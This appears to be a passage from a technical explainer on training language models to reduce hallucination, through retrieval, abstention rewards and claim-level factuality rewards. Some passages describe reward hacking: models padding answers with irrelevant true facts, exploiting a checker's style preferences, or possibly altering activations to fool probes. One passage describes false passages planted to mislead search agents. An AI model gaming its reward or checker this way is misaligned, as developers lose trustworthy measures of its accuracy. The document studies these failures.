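A model that gives someone's birthday with 20% confidence may be honest, but the user still doesn't know the date. Retrieval can supply the date. In the simplest arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and puts the best ones into the prompt. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer.

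A developer can add either of these to a finished model without changing its weights. The model then has access to more facts, but it may still misread its sources, cite them for claims they don't support, or guess when the search finds nothing useful. Training can target these faults.

### What search adds to a finished model

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without web search. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside coding, the model has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judge model looks up the sources, reading full texts and PDFs where necessary, and checks up to five claims per response. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source is wrong, doesn't exist or doesn't support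 the claim. In coding, the judge counts responses that contain an invented package, import or function.

The table shows these hallucination rates for two models. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 questions in each field other than coding.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
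| Research papers | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Coding | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, mostly because of the research and medical questions. It didn't help Opus 4.5 with coding or GPT-5.2-thinking with legal cases. These rates measure grounding, so a claim counts as a hallucination if its cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. They therefore aren't comparable with error rates on SimpleQA.

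On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted bad references and unsupported content separately. With search, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Since 29.6% of all claims failed in at least one of these ways, about 23% cited a real source that didn't support them. For GPT-5.2-thinking with search, about 46% did. In one example, a model cited the right paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, although that paper says the benchmark's answers shouldn't change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

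Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 88% of their decisions about content, so small differences between models may not mean much.

HalluHard compares systems with and without a search tool. It doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to use one.

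### What earlier methods rewarded

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. Contractors provided the training data by demonstrating the task and comparing answers. DeepMind trained GopherCite (2022) to support its answers with exact quotations, using people's judgments of whether an answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

Self-RAG (2023) replaced most of this human work with labels that originally came from GPT-4. The labels indicated whether retrieval would help, whether a passage was relevant and whether it supported the text. Self-RAG added them to the training examples as special tokens, and the model learned to produce them through supervised fine-tuning.

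Many newer search agents, such as Search-R1 (2025), use outcome-based reinforcement learning, so the developer doesn't need raters or labelled passages. But the reward no longer depends on whether the sources support the answer, so a correct guess from memory gets the same reward as a correct answer based on careful reading.

### Four cases a trained model must handle

Retrieved documents can leave a model in four different situations.

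| What the documents contain | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | Give that answer and cite the passage that supports it |
| No answer | Search again, then abstain or warn that the answer comes from memory |
| An answer that contradicts the model's memory | Judge which is more reliable |
| A false answer | Look for a better source, and abstain if there isn't one |

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions with accompanying documents. Even when the documents contained enough information, the models got some questions wrong and usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained, so better search alone would not have removed those errors.

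### When the documents don't contain the answer

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if a plausible answer follows from it. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so software can apply it without access to the correct answer. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the contexts, and it was 93% accurate on 115 examples that people had labelled. In MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 55% of the contexts were insufficient.

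Adding documents made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. But the models also gave wrong answers to many questions whose documents didn't contain enough information to answer them. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context makes a model more confident.

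Requiring models to abstain whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict. The models got 35–62% of such questions right, because they remembered the answer, filled a gap in the documents or guessed correctly between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small separate model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the main model's confidence. Withholding the riskiest answers improved the main model's accuracy on the questions it answered by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. They also fine-tuned the main model on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but it still answered wrongly more often than it abstained.

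Those models are from 2024, and their abstention rates came from questions with naturally varying documents. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) ran a more controlled test on smaller open models. It searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, first intact and then with every passage that stated the answer deleted, and compared how often the models abstained. Every model abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing. Most of the abstentions therefore reflected general caution or poor searching rather than the deletion.

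In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to make this distinction. For each training question, they run several search programs and collect the top passages. They make sure the supporting passage is present in half of the examples and replace it with another passage in the other half. Because the search programs chose most of the remaining passages for their relevance, the model can't spot an unanswerable example just by noticing that everything is off-topic.

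The model must either quote its evidence or declare that the documents are insufficient, and then answer. GRACE gives the reward in stages:

1. A response in the required format earns 0.5. Any other response earns nothing.
2. Correctly judging whether the documents are sufficient adds 1.
3. If they are sufficient, the model earns more the closer its quotation and answer are to the references.

When the documents are insufficient, the model can still answer from memory with a warning, but it gets no credit for that answer. Zhao and colleagues report that a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 2,000 annotated questions, had higher overall accuracy than much larger models.

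This reward is limited as a way to reduce confident errors. If the documents are sufficient but the model misreads them, a wrong answer still earns at least 1.5, while declaring them insufficient earns only 0.5. GRACE therefore trains a model to judge the documents but not its own ability to understand them.

### CalibraRL

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, base the reward on the model's performance instead of a sufficiency label. Their starting point is TruthRL's three-way reward (1, 0 or −1). They change the reward for answers so that it depends on confidence, and the reward for abstaining so that it depends on the other responses to the same question. The method, published in October 2026, works as follows:

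1. Put the same five Wikipedia passages in the prompt each time and sample 32 responses to the question.
2. Sort the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.
3. Reward each answer according to its correctness and the model's confidence.
4. Reward the abstentions according to how many of the answers were wrong.
5. Update the model with standard GRPO, including division by the standard deviation.

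The confidence c in step 3 is the average probability of the tokens the model generated. The model doesn't state it. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

reward for answering = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns a reward of 0.995 and a wrong one −1.405. At 50%, the rewards are 0.875 and −1.125. Confident errors therefore earn lower rewards, but a wrong answer never earns more than −1, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with low confidence.

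Step 4 estimates the probability P that the model's accuracy on this question, when it answers, is below 50%. Before seeing any responses, the method treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After C correct and W wrong answers, the estimate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + C and 1 + W. The reward is

reward for abstaining = 0.5 × (2P − 1)

The table shows how this works for small groups.

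| Correct answers | Wrong answers | P | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 7 | 99.6% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 2 | 14% | −0.36 |

One wrong answer is weak evidence, so it raises the reward only halfway to its maximum. If the model abstains in every response, each one earns 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that has already stopped answering would therefore keep abstaining.

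If each answer in the earlier group of two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know" has 90% confidence, the abstention's advantage rises from 0.44 under TruthRL to 0.87 under CalibraRL. With five right answers and two wrong ones at the same confidence, it falls from −0.44 to −0.56. CalibraRL therefore pushes the model in the same directions as TruthRL, but more strongly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on three question sets, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. All the methods in the table used the same retrieved passages. DTA uses preference training to teach a model when to answer from documents. The figures are averages over the three sets, calculated from the paper's metrics.

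| Method | Llama-3-8B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33% / 31% / 36% | 39% / 35% / 25% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47% / 53% / 0% | 45% / 54% / 1% |
| R-Tuning | 31% / 16% / 53% | 36% / 23% / 41% |
| DTA | 38% / 32% / 31% | 42% / 36% / 23% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 54% / 46% / 0% | 55% / 45% / 0% |
| TruthRL | 42% / 20% / 37% | 38% / 23% / 39% |
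| CalibraRL | 36% / 14% / 50% | 40% / 19% / 41% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL gave more correct answers and fewer errors than TruthRL. For Llama-3-8B, it lost one correct answer for every error it avoided, so the two methods tie at an error penalty of 1. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 65% to 69%, but only because it abstained more. At a penalty of 3, CalibraRL would score below zero with both models, which is worse than abstaining on every question. This is to be expected, since its rewards use a cut-off of 50%.

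The two changes to the reward seem to have similar effects. With Llama-3-8B, removing the confidence term raised the error rate from 14% to 16%, as did replacing the adaptive abstention reward with 0. Either change alone therefore achieves most of the reduction from TruthRL's 20%. All the runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that calibration error fell by 31% on average. For Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, it fell from 0.32 to 0.19. They measured calibration only on the questions the model answered, and its accuracy on those rose from 43% to 69%. The improvement seems to come from answering fewer questions that it gets wrong, rather than from lower confidence. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence must have risen, from about 75% to 88%. A calibration error of 0.19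 is still large, so these token probabilities need correcting before a developer can use them as estimates of q.

### Training search agents to abstain

CalibraRL gives the model a fixed set of passages. A search agent must also decide how much to search, so it may learn to abstain instead of searching further.

Models trained with a right-or-wrong reward usually abstain too little. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with ReSearch, a search agent made by training that model with a reward for correctness. Correct answers rose from 41% to 51%, but abstentions fell from 19% to 4%, and errors rose from 40% to 45%. The test had only 80 questions, so the rise in errors could be due to chance. A larger test by Yang and colleagues also found a fall in abstention. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to give answers that exactly matched the reference answer, and within 100 training steps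 its abstention rate on questions with deleted evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

BAPO gives a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", but only if none of the eight responses to a question is correct. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used this reward from the beginning of training, the model learned to give up on hard questions, which limited its accuracy. BAPO therefore turns the reward off early in training unless abstentions fall below 5%. Once accuracy stops improving, it turns the reward on, except for questions where the responses contain many different answers, which the researchers treat as a sign that the model is still exploring.

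AWA-RL, the method that Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, propose, sets a separate abstention reward for each question. Before training the model to abstain, they estimate the probability p that it answers the question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, a question with p = 30% gives 0.7 for abstaining, much more than the 0.3 that answering earns on average. If γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so the model does better to answer. The break-even point falls from 50% to about 25%. AWA-RL also lowers the abstention reward when the model abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the model abstains less.

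The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. The results below are averages over three sets of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| 0.2 for every question | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 53% | 28% | 19% |
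| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 46% | 16% | 38% |

With γ = 0.2, the model's error rate fell by 16 points and its rate of correct answers fell by 2 points, so it is the better model at any error penalty above about 0.15. The fixed reward produced a similar error rate but 4 points fewer correct answers.

Without the initial fine-tuning, a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made the model abstain on 99.9% of the questions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also weakened stated thresholds, probably contributed. In a group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. An untrained search agent produces many groups without a correct answer, so even a tiny reward can have a large effect. When trained with AWA-RL from the same starting point, the model answered 46% of the questions correctly and abstained on 25%.

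AWA-RL did much worse when Yang and colleagues tested the released model. It never abstained on questions whose evidence had been deleted, although it had abstained on about a fifth of the questions in its developers' tests. Differences in the prompts or search software might explain this, but if so, the learned abstention depends heavily on training conditions.

Another approach divides the work between two models. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes DAC, a method that trains a searcher to find evidence and a generator to answer or abstain. When the researchers forced the generator to answer questions it had abstained on, its accuracy dropped substantially, so it had been abstaining on the harder questions. A deployed system could search again when the generator abstains. However, the researchers disabled abstention in their main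 comparison with other search agents.

### When a source contradicts memory or is wrong

When a document contradicts what the model remembers, either one could be wrong. Suppose a collection of documents is right on 95% of questions and the model's memory on 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the document is the right one 93% of the time. If the collection is right on 80% of questions and the model on 90%, the document is the right one 31% of the time. A model trained to always follow the document would do well with the first collection and badly with the second.

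EchoSpec's training includes conflicts between sources and the model's memory. For some questions, Yang and colleagues edit the primary passage, the one that establishes the answer, so that it gives a different answer, and they reward the model for following the edited passage. This teaches the model to trust primary sources over memory, which makes sense only if those sources are reliable.

The main experiment tested the effect of false claims that appear on several pages by leaving the primary passage in the index and adding up to eight paraphrases of a false claim. Search-R1 and three sizes of Qwen2.5 lost 29–48% of their previously correct answers after one false passage was added and 58–66% after eight. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did no better than the one with 7 billion.

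The false passages worked mainly by displacing the true one from the top search results, because the agent stopped searching once it had found an answer. With eight false passages, agents that still retrieved the primary passage switched to the false answer 25–34% of the time, compared with 70–85% for agents that didn't retrieve it. Training should therefore encourage the agent to keep searching after it finds an answer.

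EchoSpec does this in two stages. A larger model first produces examples of successful searches, using hints about which articles lead to the evidence. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune the smaller model on the searches. Then they use reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the primary passage, or for abstaining when that passage has been deleted
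- 0.25 for a correct answer without retrieving it
- 0 for abstaining when the evidence is available
- −0.1 for an error

The agent also earns a bonus for finding the relevant articles, regardless of its answer. The training subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When the researchers restored the division, abstention on answerable questions rose to 61–79% within 50 steps.

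The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last row covers seven ordinary sets of questions without added or deleted passages.

| Measure | Untrained | Exact-match reward | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned for the false claim, eight false passages | 59% | 68% | 29% |
| Accuracy with eight false passages | 6% | 8% | 17% |
| Abstention when the evidence is deleted | 49% | 1% | 38% |
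| Accuracy when answering, ordinary questions | 41% | 37% | 47% |

EchoSpec halved the number of answers that the false passages overturned, but accuracy with those passages was still only 17%. It also didn't fully restore the untrained model's tendency to abstain. The EchoSpec model abstained on 28% of questions when the evidence was available and 38% when it was deleted. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two situations better, abstaining on 25% and 53%, respectively.

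The small error penalty may be part of the reason. A penalty of 0.1 makes answering worthwhile whenever q is above 9%, so the reward does little to discourage guessing. Removing the penalty lowered the abstention rate to 21% on questions whose evidence had been deleted. A developer who wants a more cautious agent could try a higher penalty, but would first need training questions for which the primary evidence is known. Those are easier to build from Wikipedia than from the live web, where search rankings change and the primary source may be wrong.

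## Training long answers claim by claim

A single grade works well when the response is a name or a number, but a biography or a report makes dozens of claims, and usually some are true and some are false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people and found an average of 26 to 41 separate claims per response. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't.

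If a response counts as correct only when every claim is true, most long responses fail. A model with a 95% chance of getting each claim right, independently of the others, will write a 30-claim biography without errors only 21% of the time. At 90% per claim, this falls to 4%. This grading method also gives the same score to a biography with one wrong date and one that is almost entirely invented.

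### Splitting, checking and counting

FActScore grades the claims instead:

1. Split the response into atomic facts, which are short statements containing one piece of information each.
2. Check each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

The result is the response's precision. A model's average excludes responses in which it abstained. The method assumes that all facts matter equally, that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions suit biographies better than political arguments.

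Human checkers measured a precision of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure. Claims later in a response were also less accurate than earlier ones, a pattern that short-answer tests can't reveal. PerplexityAI's citations were little help in spotting errors because 36.0% of its supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported sentences.

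Human checking cost about $4 per response, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into facts and another compares each fact with retrieved passages. SAFE, a tool released in 2024 with the LongFact question set, checks claims through Google Search and so covers more subjects. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

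SAFE also measures completeness. Nobody can list every fact a good answer might include, so the developer chooses a target number, K. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. The score depends heavily on K, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell to 66.4 with K = 178.

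### How saying less raises the score

For example, a model could make ten claims about a person. It assigns high confidence to four, all of which are true. It assigns fairly high confidence to another three, two of which are true, and low confidence to the last three, one of which is true. The table shows how four versions of its answer score on different measures. In the last two columns, each false claim reduces the score by an error penalty.

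| Claims included | True | False | Precision | F1@10 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7 | 3 | 70% | 0.70 | 4 | −2 |
| The seven it is at least fairly sure of | 6 | 1 | 86% | 0.71 | 5 | 3 |
| The four it is sure of | 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.57 | 4 | 4 |
| One of those four | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |

Precision gives the one-claim answer full marks, so a model rewarded only for precision can score well by saying very little. F1@K corrects this but, like SimpleQA's F-score, can reward adding claims that are probably false. Below the target length, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. In this example, adding a claim with a 36% chance of being true would raise the seven-claim answer's expected score. An error penalty lets the developer choose the threshold directly, although none of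 the training methods below applies one to individual claims.

### Early methods: FactTune and FLAME

Once software could score a long response, developers could use the scores for preference training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled several responses per prompt from a Llama model and paired them up. In each pair, they marked the response with the higher truthfulness score as the better one, then trained with DPO. Their method, FactTune, has two versions:

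- One scores responses with FActScore, using Wikipedia.
- The other needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answers it 20 times. The share of samples that give the most common answer is the claim's score.

Compared with Llama-2-chat, FactTune reduced the share of wrong claims by 58% in biographies and 40% in medical answers for models with 7 billion parameters. The Wikipedia version was the only method Tian and colleagues tested that produced more correct statements and fewer wrong ones than supervised fine-tuning on both tasks. The version without a source fell just short of that, and it can't correct a false claim that the model repeats consistently. The tests used new people and medical conditions but the same kinds of question as training. The researchers checked that the claims stayed relevant, but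 their experiments focused on these two tasks rather than on general instructions.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested whether a model could learn from more accurate biographies. Llama-2 7B had a precision of 39.1% when writing from memory and 55.4% when writing from retrieved text. After fine-tuning on the biographies written from retrieved text, its precision when writing from memory fell to 35.7%. With DPO, using those biographies as the better responses and the model's own as the worse ones, it fell to 23.5%. When FActScore was used to choose both the better and worse responses from the model's own, DPO raised precision to 41.6%. The two drops fit the finding that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to invent others.

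FLAME therefore trains on the model's own responses when an instruction calls for facts, and on human responses for other instructions, such as writing a story. It also adds preference pairs for factuality to the usual pairs for helpfulness. It raised Llama-2 70B's FActScore by 5.6 points over standard training. On general instructions, a judge model preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so the model apparently didn't become less helpful.

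A preferred response can still contain errors, and DPO makes those more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by scoring each sentence for accuracy and training only on the correct sentences in the preferred response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

FactTune and FLAME collect their preference pairs before DPO begins. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO instead, so the model learned from new responses throughout training. Each response needed a score immediately, but VeriScore, a checker similar to SAFE, took about two minutes per response. Running the extraction, searches and checks in parallel reduced this to under five seconds.

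A reward for supported claims alone can favor irrelevant ones. In an early run, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many true facts about immigration law. They therefore designed a reward with three parts. With F for supported claims and T for all claims, it is

reward = F/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + F) + b × (1 if a judge prefers the response to the original model's, otherwise 0)

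The three terms cover precision, detail and relevance, with a and b as weights. The +1 in the first term discourages extremely short answers. For the four versions of the ten-claim answer, from longest to shortest, that term is 0.64, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.50. The one-claim answer now scores worst, but the answer with four safe claims still scores best.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's.

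| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (a = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (b = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01, b = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1, b = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

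A developer who looked only at claim counts would have chosen the model with the lowest win rate. That model had the best precision and over 60% more supported claims, but it had filled its answers with true, general statements that were less relevant to the question.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues present all three terms as their method, but their main model gives the detail term a weight of zero. That model made half as many unsupported claims as before, and more supported ones. DPO reached almost the same precision (the share of claims that were true), at 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, so the advantage of their GRPO method was in the quality of the answers. They didn't report tests of other abilities, such as mathematics or coding.

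Preparing the evidence in advance also makes checking faster. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a factual checklist written for each question before training starts, and adds rewards for general quality, correct format and concise answers.

### Paying only when no contradiction turns up

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, don't count claims during training at all. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward works as follows:

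1. For each training prompt, save up to ten relevant web pages in advance.
2. Retrieve the eight passages from those pages that best match the model's response.
3. Ask another model, Qwen3-32B, whether the response contradicts any of them.
4. Give a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds one.

An all-or-nothing grade can work in GRPO, where it only has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, even though it is a poor way to compare models. A response that leaves out a doubtful claim is more likely to earn the reward than one that includes it.

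The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and counted claims only when they tested it. Over two sets of long-answer questions, the average share of wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. In biographies, the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The shorter biographies mostly left out false claims, as a developer would want.

On short questions, the reward gives "I don't know" 1 point, the same as a correct answer. An answer with probability q of being correct earns q points on average, so the reward by itself never favors answering. The model still answers some questions because the KL penalty discourages it from moving too far from the original model. On PopQA, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Errors fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. The trained model therefore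 scores better than the original if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.05 of the credit for a correct answer. On GPQA, where it lost more correct answers, the two models score equally at a penalty of about 0.2.

The strength of the KL penalty is therefore critical. In one comparison, a weight of 0.001 led to short, uninformative answers and a lower win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, while a weight of 0.003 prevented both problems. The main run with Qwen3-8B still used 0.001, so the right value seems to depend on the model.

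Training largely preserved general ability. Qwen3-8B's average over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Its AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7 to 53.9, whereas training with a VeriScore reward lowered it to 42.2. Some of this stability comes from the researchers' rule of stopping training if a score on any of these tests fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore comparison appears to leave out the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found necessary, so it doesn't show that a binary reward is better than their full method.

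Rewarding Qwen3-8B for the general quality of its responses, which another model rated from 0 to 10, raised the share of wrong claims in its long answers to 65.4%.

### Rewards from inside the model

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, has tried replacing most of the outside checking with probes on a model's internal activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained these probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

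One probe finds factual claims in a response by Gemma-3-12B, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retraction or correction, and Gemma itself judges whether the text is clear and on topic. The reward is the product of these scores.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims, but most of it requires the probes to keep running after training:

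- 10 points come from the trained model writing fewer false claims on its own.
- 35 points come from inserting retractions and corrections into the response as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the response more accurate.
- 13 points come from retracting or correcting the flagged claims themselves.

The system also generates 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose one. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. A developer who deploys the trained model without the probes should expect a reduction of about 10%.

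The trained model made 63.4 claims per response, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve its 10% by saying less. Inserting corrections, however, lowered the number to 59.1. Scores on ten standard tests were similar before and after training, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The main advantage is cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also extracted more useful information from Gemma than its own written judgements provided. When there were 256 interventions to choose from, choices based on the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's ratings.

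The table compares the three newer methods. For the Goodfire method, it shows the trained model without the probes.

| Reward | Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and relevance | Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 32% of claims | Supported: 23.5 → 29.0 | Win rate of 54%; no other tests reported |
| No contradiction | Qwen3-8B | 62% → 38% of claims | Correct, in biographies: 8.8 → 8.6 | Ten-test average: 61.6 → 62.2 |
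| Internal features | Gemma-3-12B | 10% fewer | All claims: 63.6 → 63.4 | Similar on ten tests |

### Keeping doubtful claims and marking them

A model that leaves out doubtful claims also leaves out the ones that are true. Marking such claims "Uncertain", as HALT does, is one way to keep them, and reinforcement learning can train a model to express its doubt more precisely.

Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a long answer by how well it helps a reader predict the answers to related questions. If a paragraph about a treaty includes "It was probably signed in 1846, though I'm only 70% sure", a sensible reader would give 1846 a probability of about 70%. The model's reward is higher when the reader's forecast gives more probability to the true answer. Saying less doesn't help, because a reader with no information can only guess.

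Human readers would be too slow for training, so a small neural network takes their place. It extracts the possible answers from the text and assigns a probability to each. This is easy when the text lists the answers with percentages, so training can push the model to write for the network rather than for people. A KL penalty limits this, and the evaluation uses forecasts by people and by a larger language model instead of the small network's.

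Wu and colleagues have the model divide its final solution to a mathematics problem into steps, and state a confidence and a reason for any doubt with each one. Training checks only the final answer. The method combines the confidences into one number and applies the Brier reward to it. They compared two ways of combining them:

- The product treats errors in different steps as independent. Ten steps with 80% confidence each give 0.8^10, or about 11%.
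- The minimum uses the least certain step, so the response gets 11% only if the model gives some step a confidence of 11%.

With the product, a model can report a realistic total while being overconfident at every step. The minimum encourages the model to find the weakest step. The table shows results for individual claims on BeyondAIME, with GPT-5 judging which claims were correct.

| Qwen3-4B | Correct claims | Calibration error | AUROC |
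|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56% | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Product | 50% | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 54% | 0.26 | 0.79 |

The minimum was better for individual claims, while the product was slightly better for whole responses. The model learned to rank its steps without any labels for them, which is impressive, but a calibration error of 0.26 is still large. PPO's critic worked well for whole responses but was unsuitable here because its estimate fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier step that had caused it.

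This method requires the steps to lead to one answer that software can check. A biography has no final answer, and a wrong birthplace doesn't make the list of films wrong. Training on biographies would still require some way to check the individual claims.

### When the checker is wrong

The automatic checkers in the FActScore study could match the human average closely, but the best checker depended on the model being evaluated. One checker was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI, which is more than FLAME's whole gain. Since training changes how a model writes, part of an apparent improvement may be checker error.

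An average can also be accurate when many of the checker's verdicts are wrong, if the errors cancel out. They don't necessarily cancel out in training, because a model can learn to make the kinds of false claim that the checker accepts. When ChatGPT served as the checker, most of its mistakes were accepting false claims.

Rewarding a model for supported claims also differs from rewarding it for avoiding contradictions. Suppose a biography says that a minor actor once worked as a baker, and no retrieved page mentions it. A reward for supported claims penalizes the statement even if it is true, which encourages the model to stick to well-documented facts. A reward for avoiding contradictions accepts the statement even if the model made it up, so the model can still invent details that nobody has written about.

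Chen, Asai and colleagues saw models learn several ways to get higher scores from the checker without giving better answers. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements. When the checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the higher ratings it gave to certain styles.

Internal probes carry a similar risk, since a model might learn to change its activations so that a probe no longer detects a falsehood. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma during training. The trained model could still learn to write text that the probes would misjudge. The researchers found no sign of this but caution that longer training might change the result. Gemini both labeled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so any false claim that it consistently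 marks as true would be missed by both the probes and the final grading.

Using different checkers for training and testing reduces this problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did so, but they did not have people check the results, citing a cost of about $4 per response. Checking 100 responses from before training and 100 from after would cost about $800, which seems affordable for a project that used dozens of high-end processors.

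## Testing whether the gains carry over to new domains

Most results so far come from test questions that resemble the training questions. Users ask about many other things, and a developer can't train on every subject.

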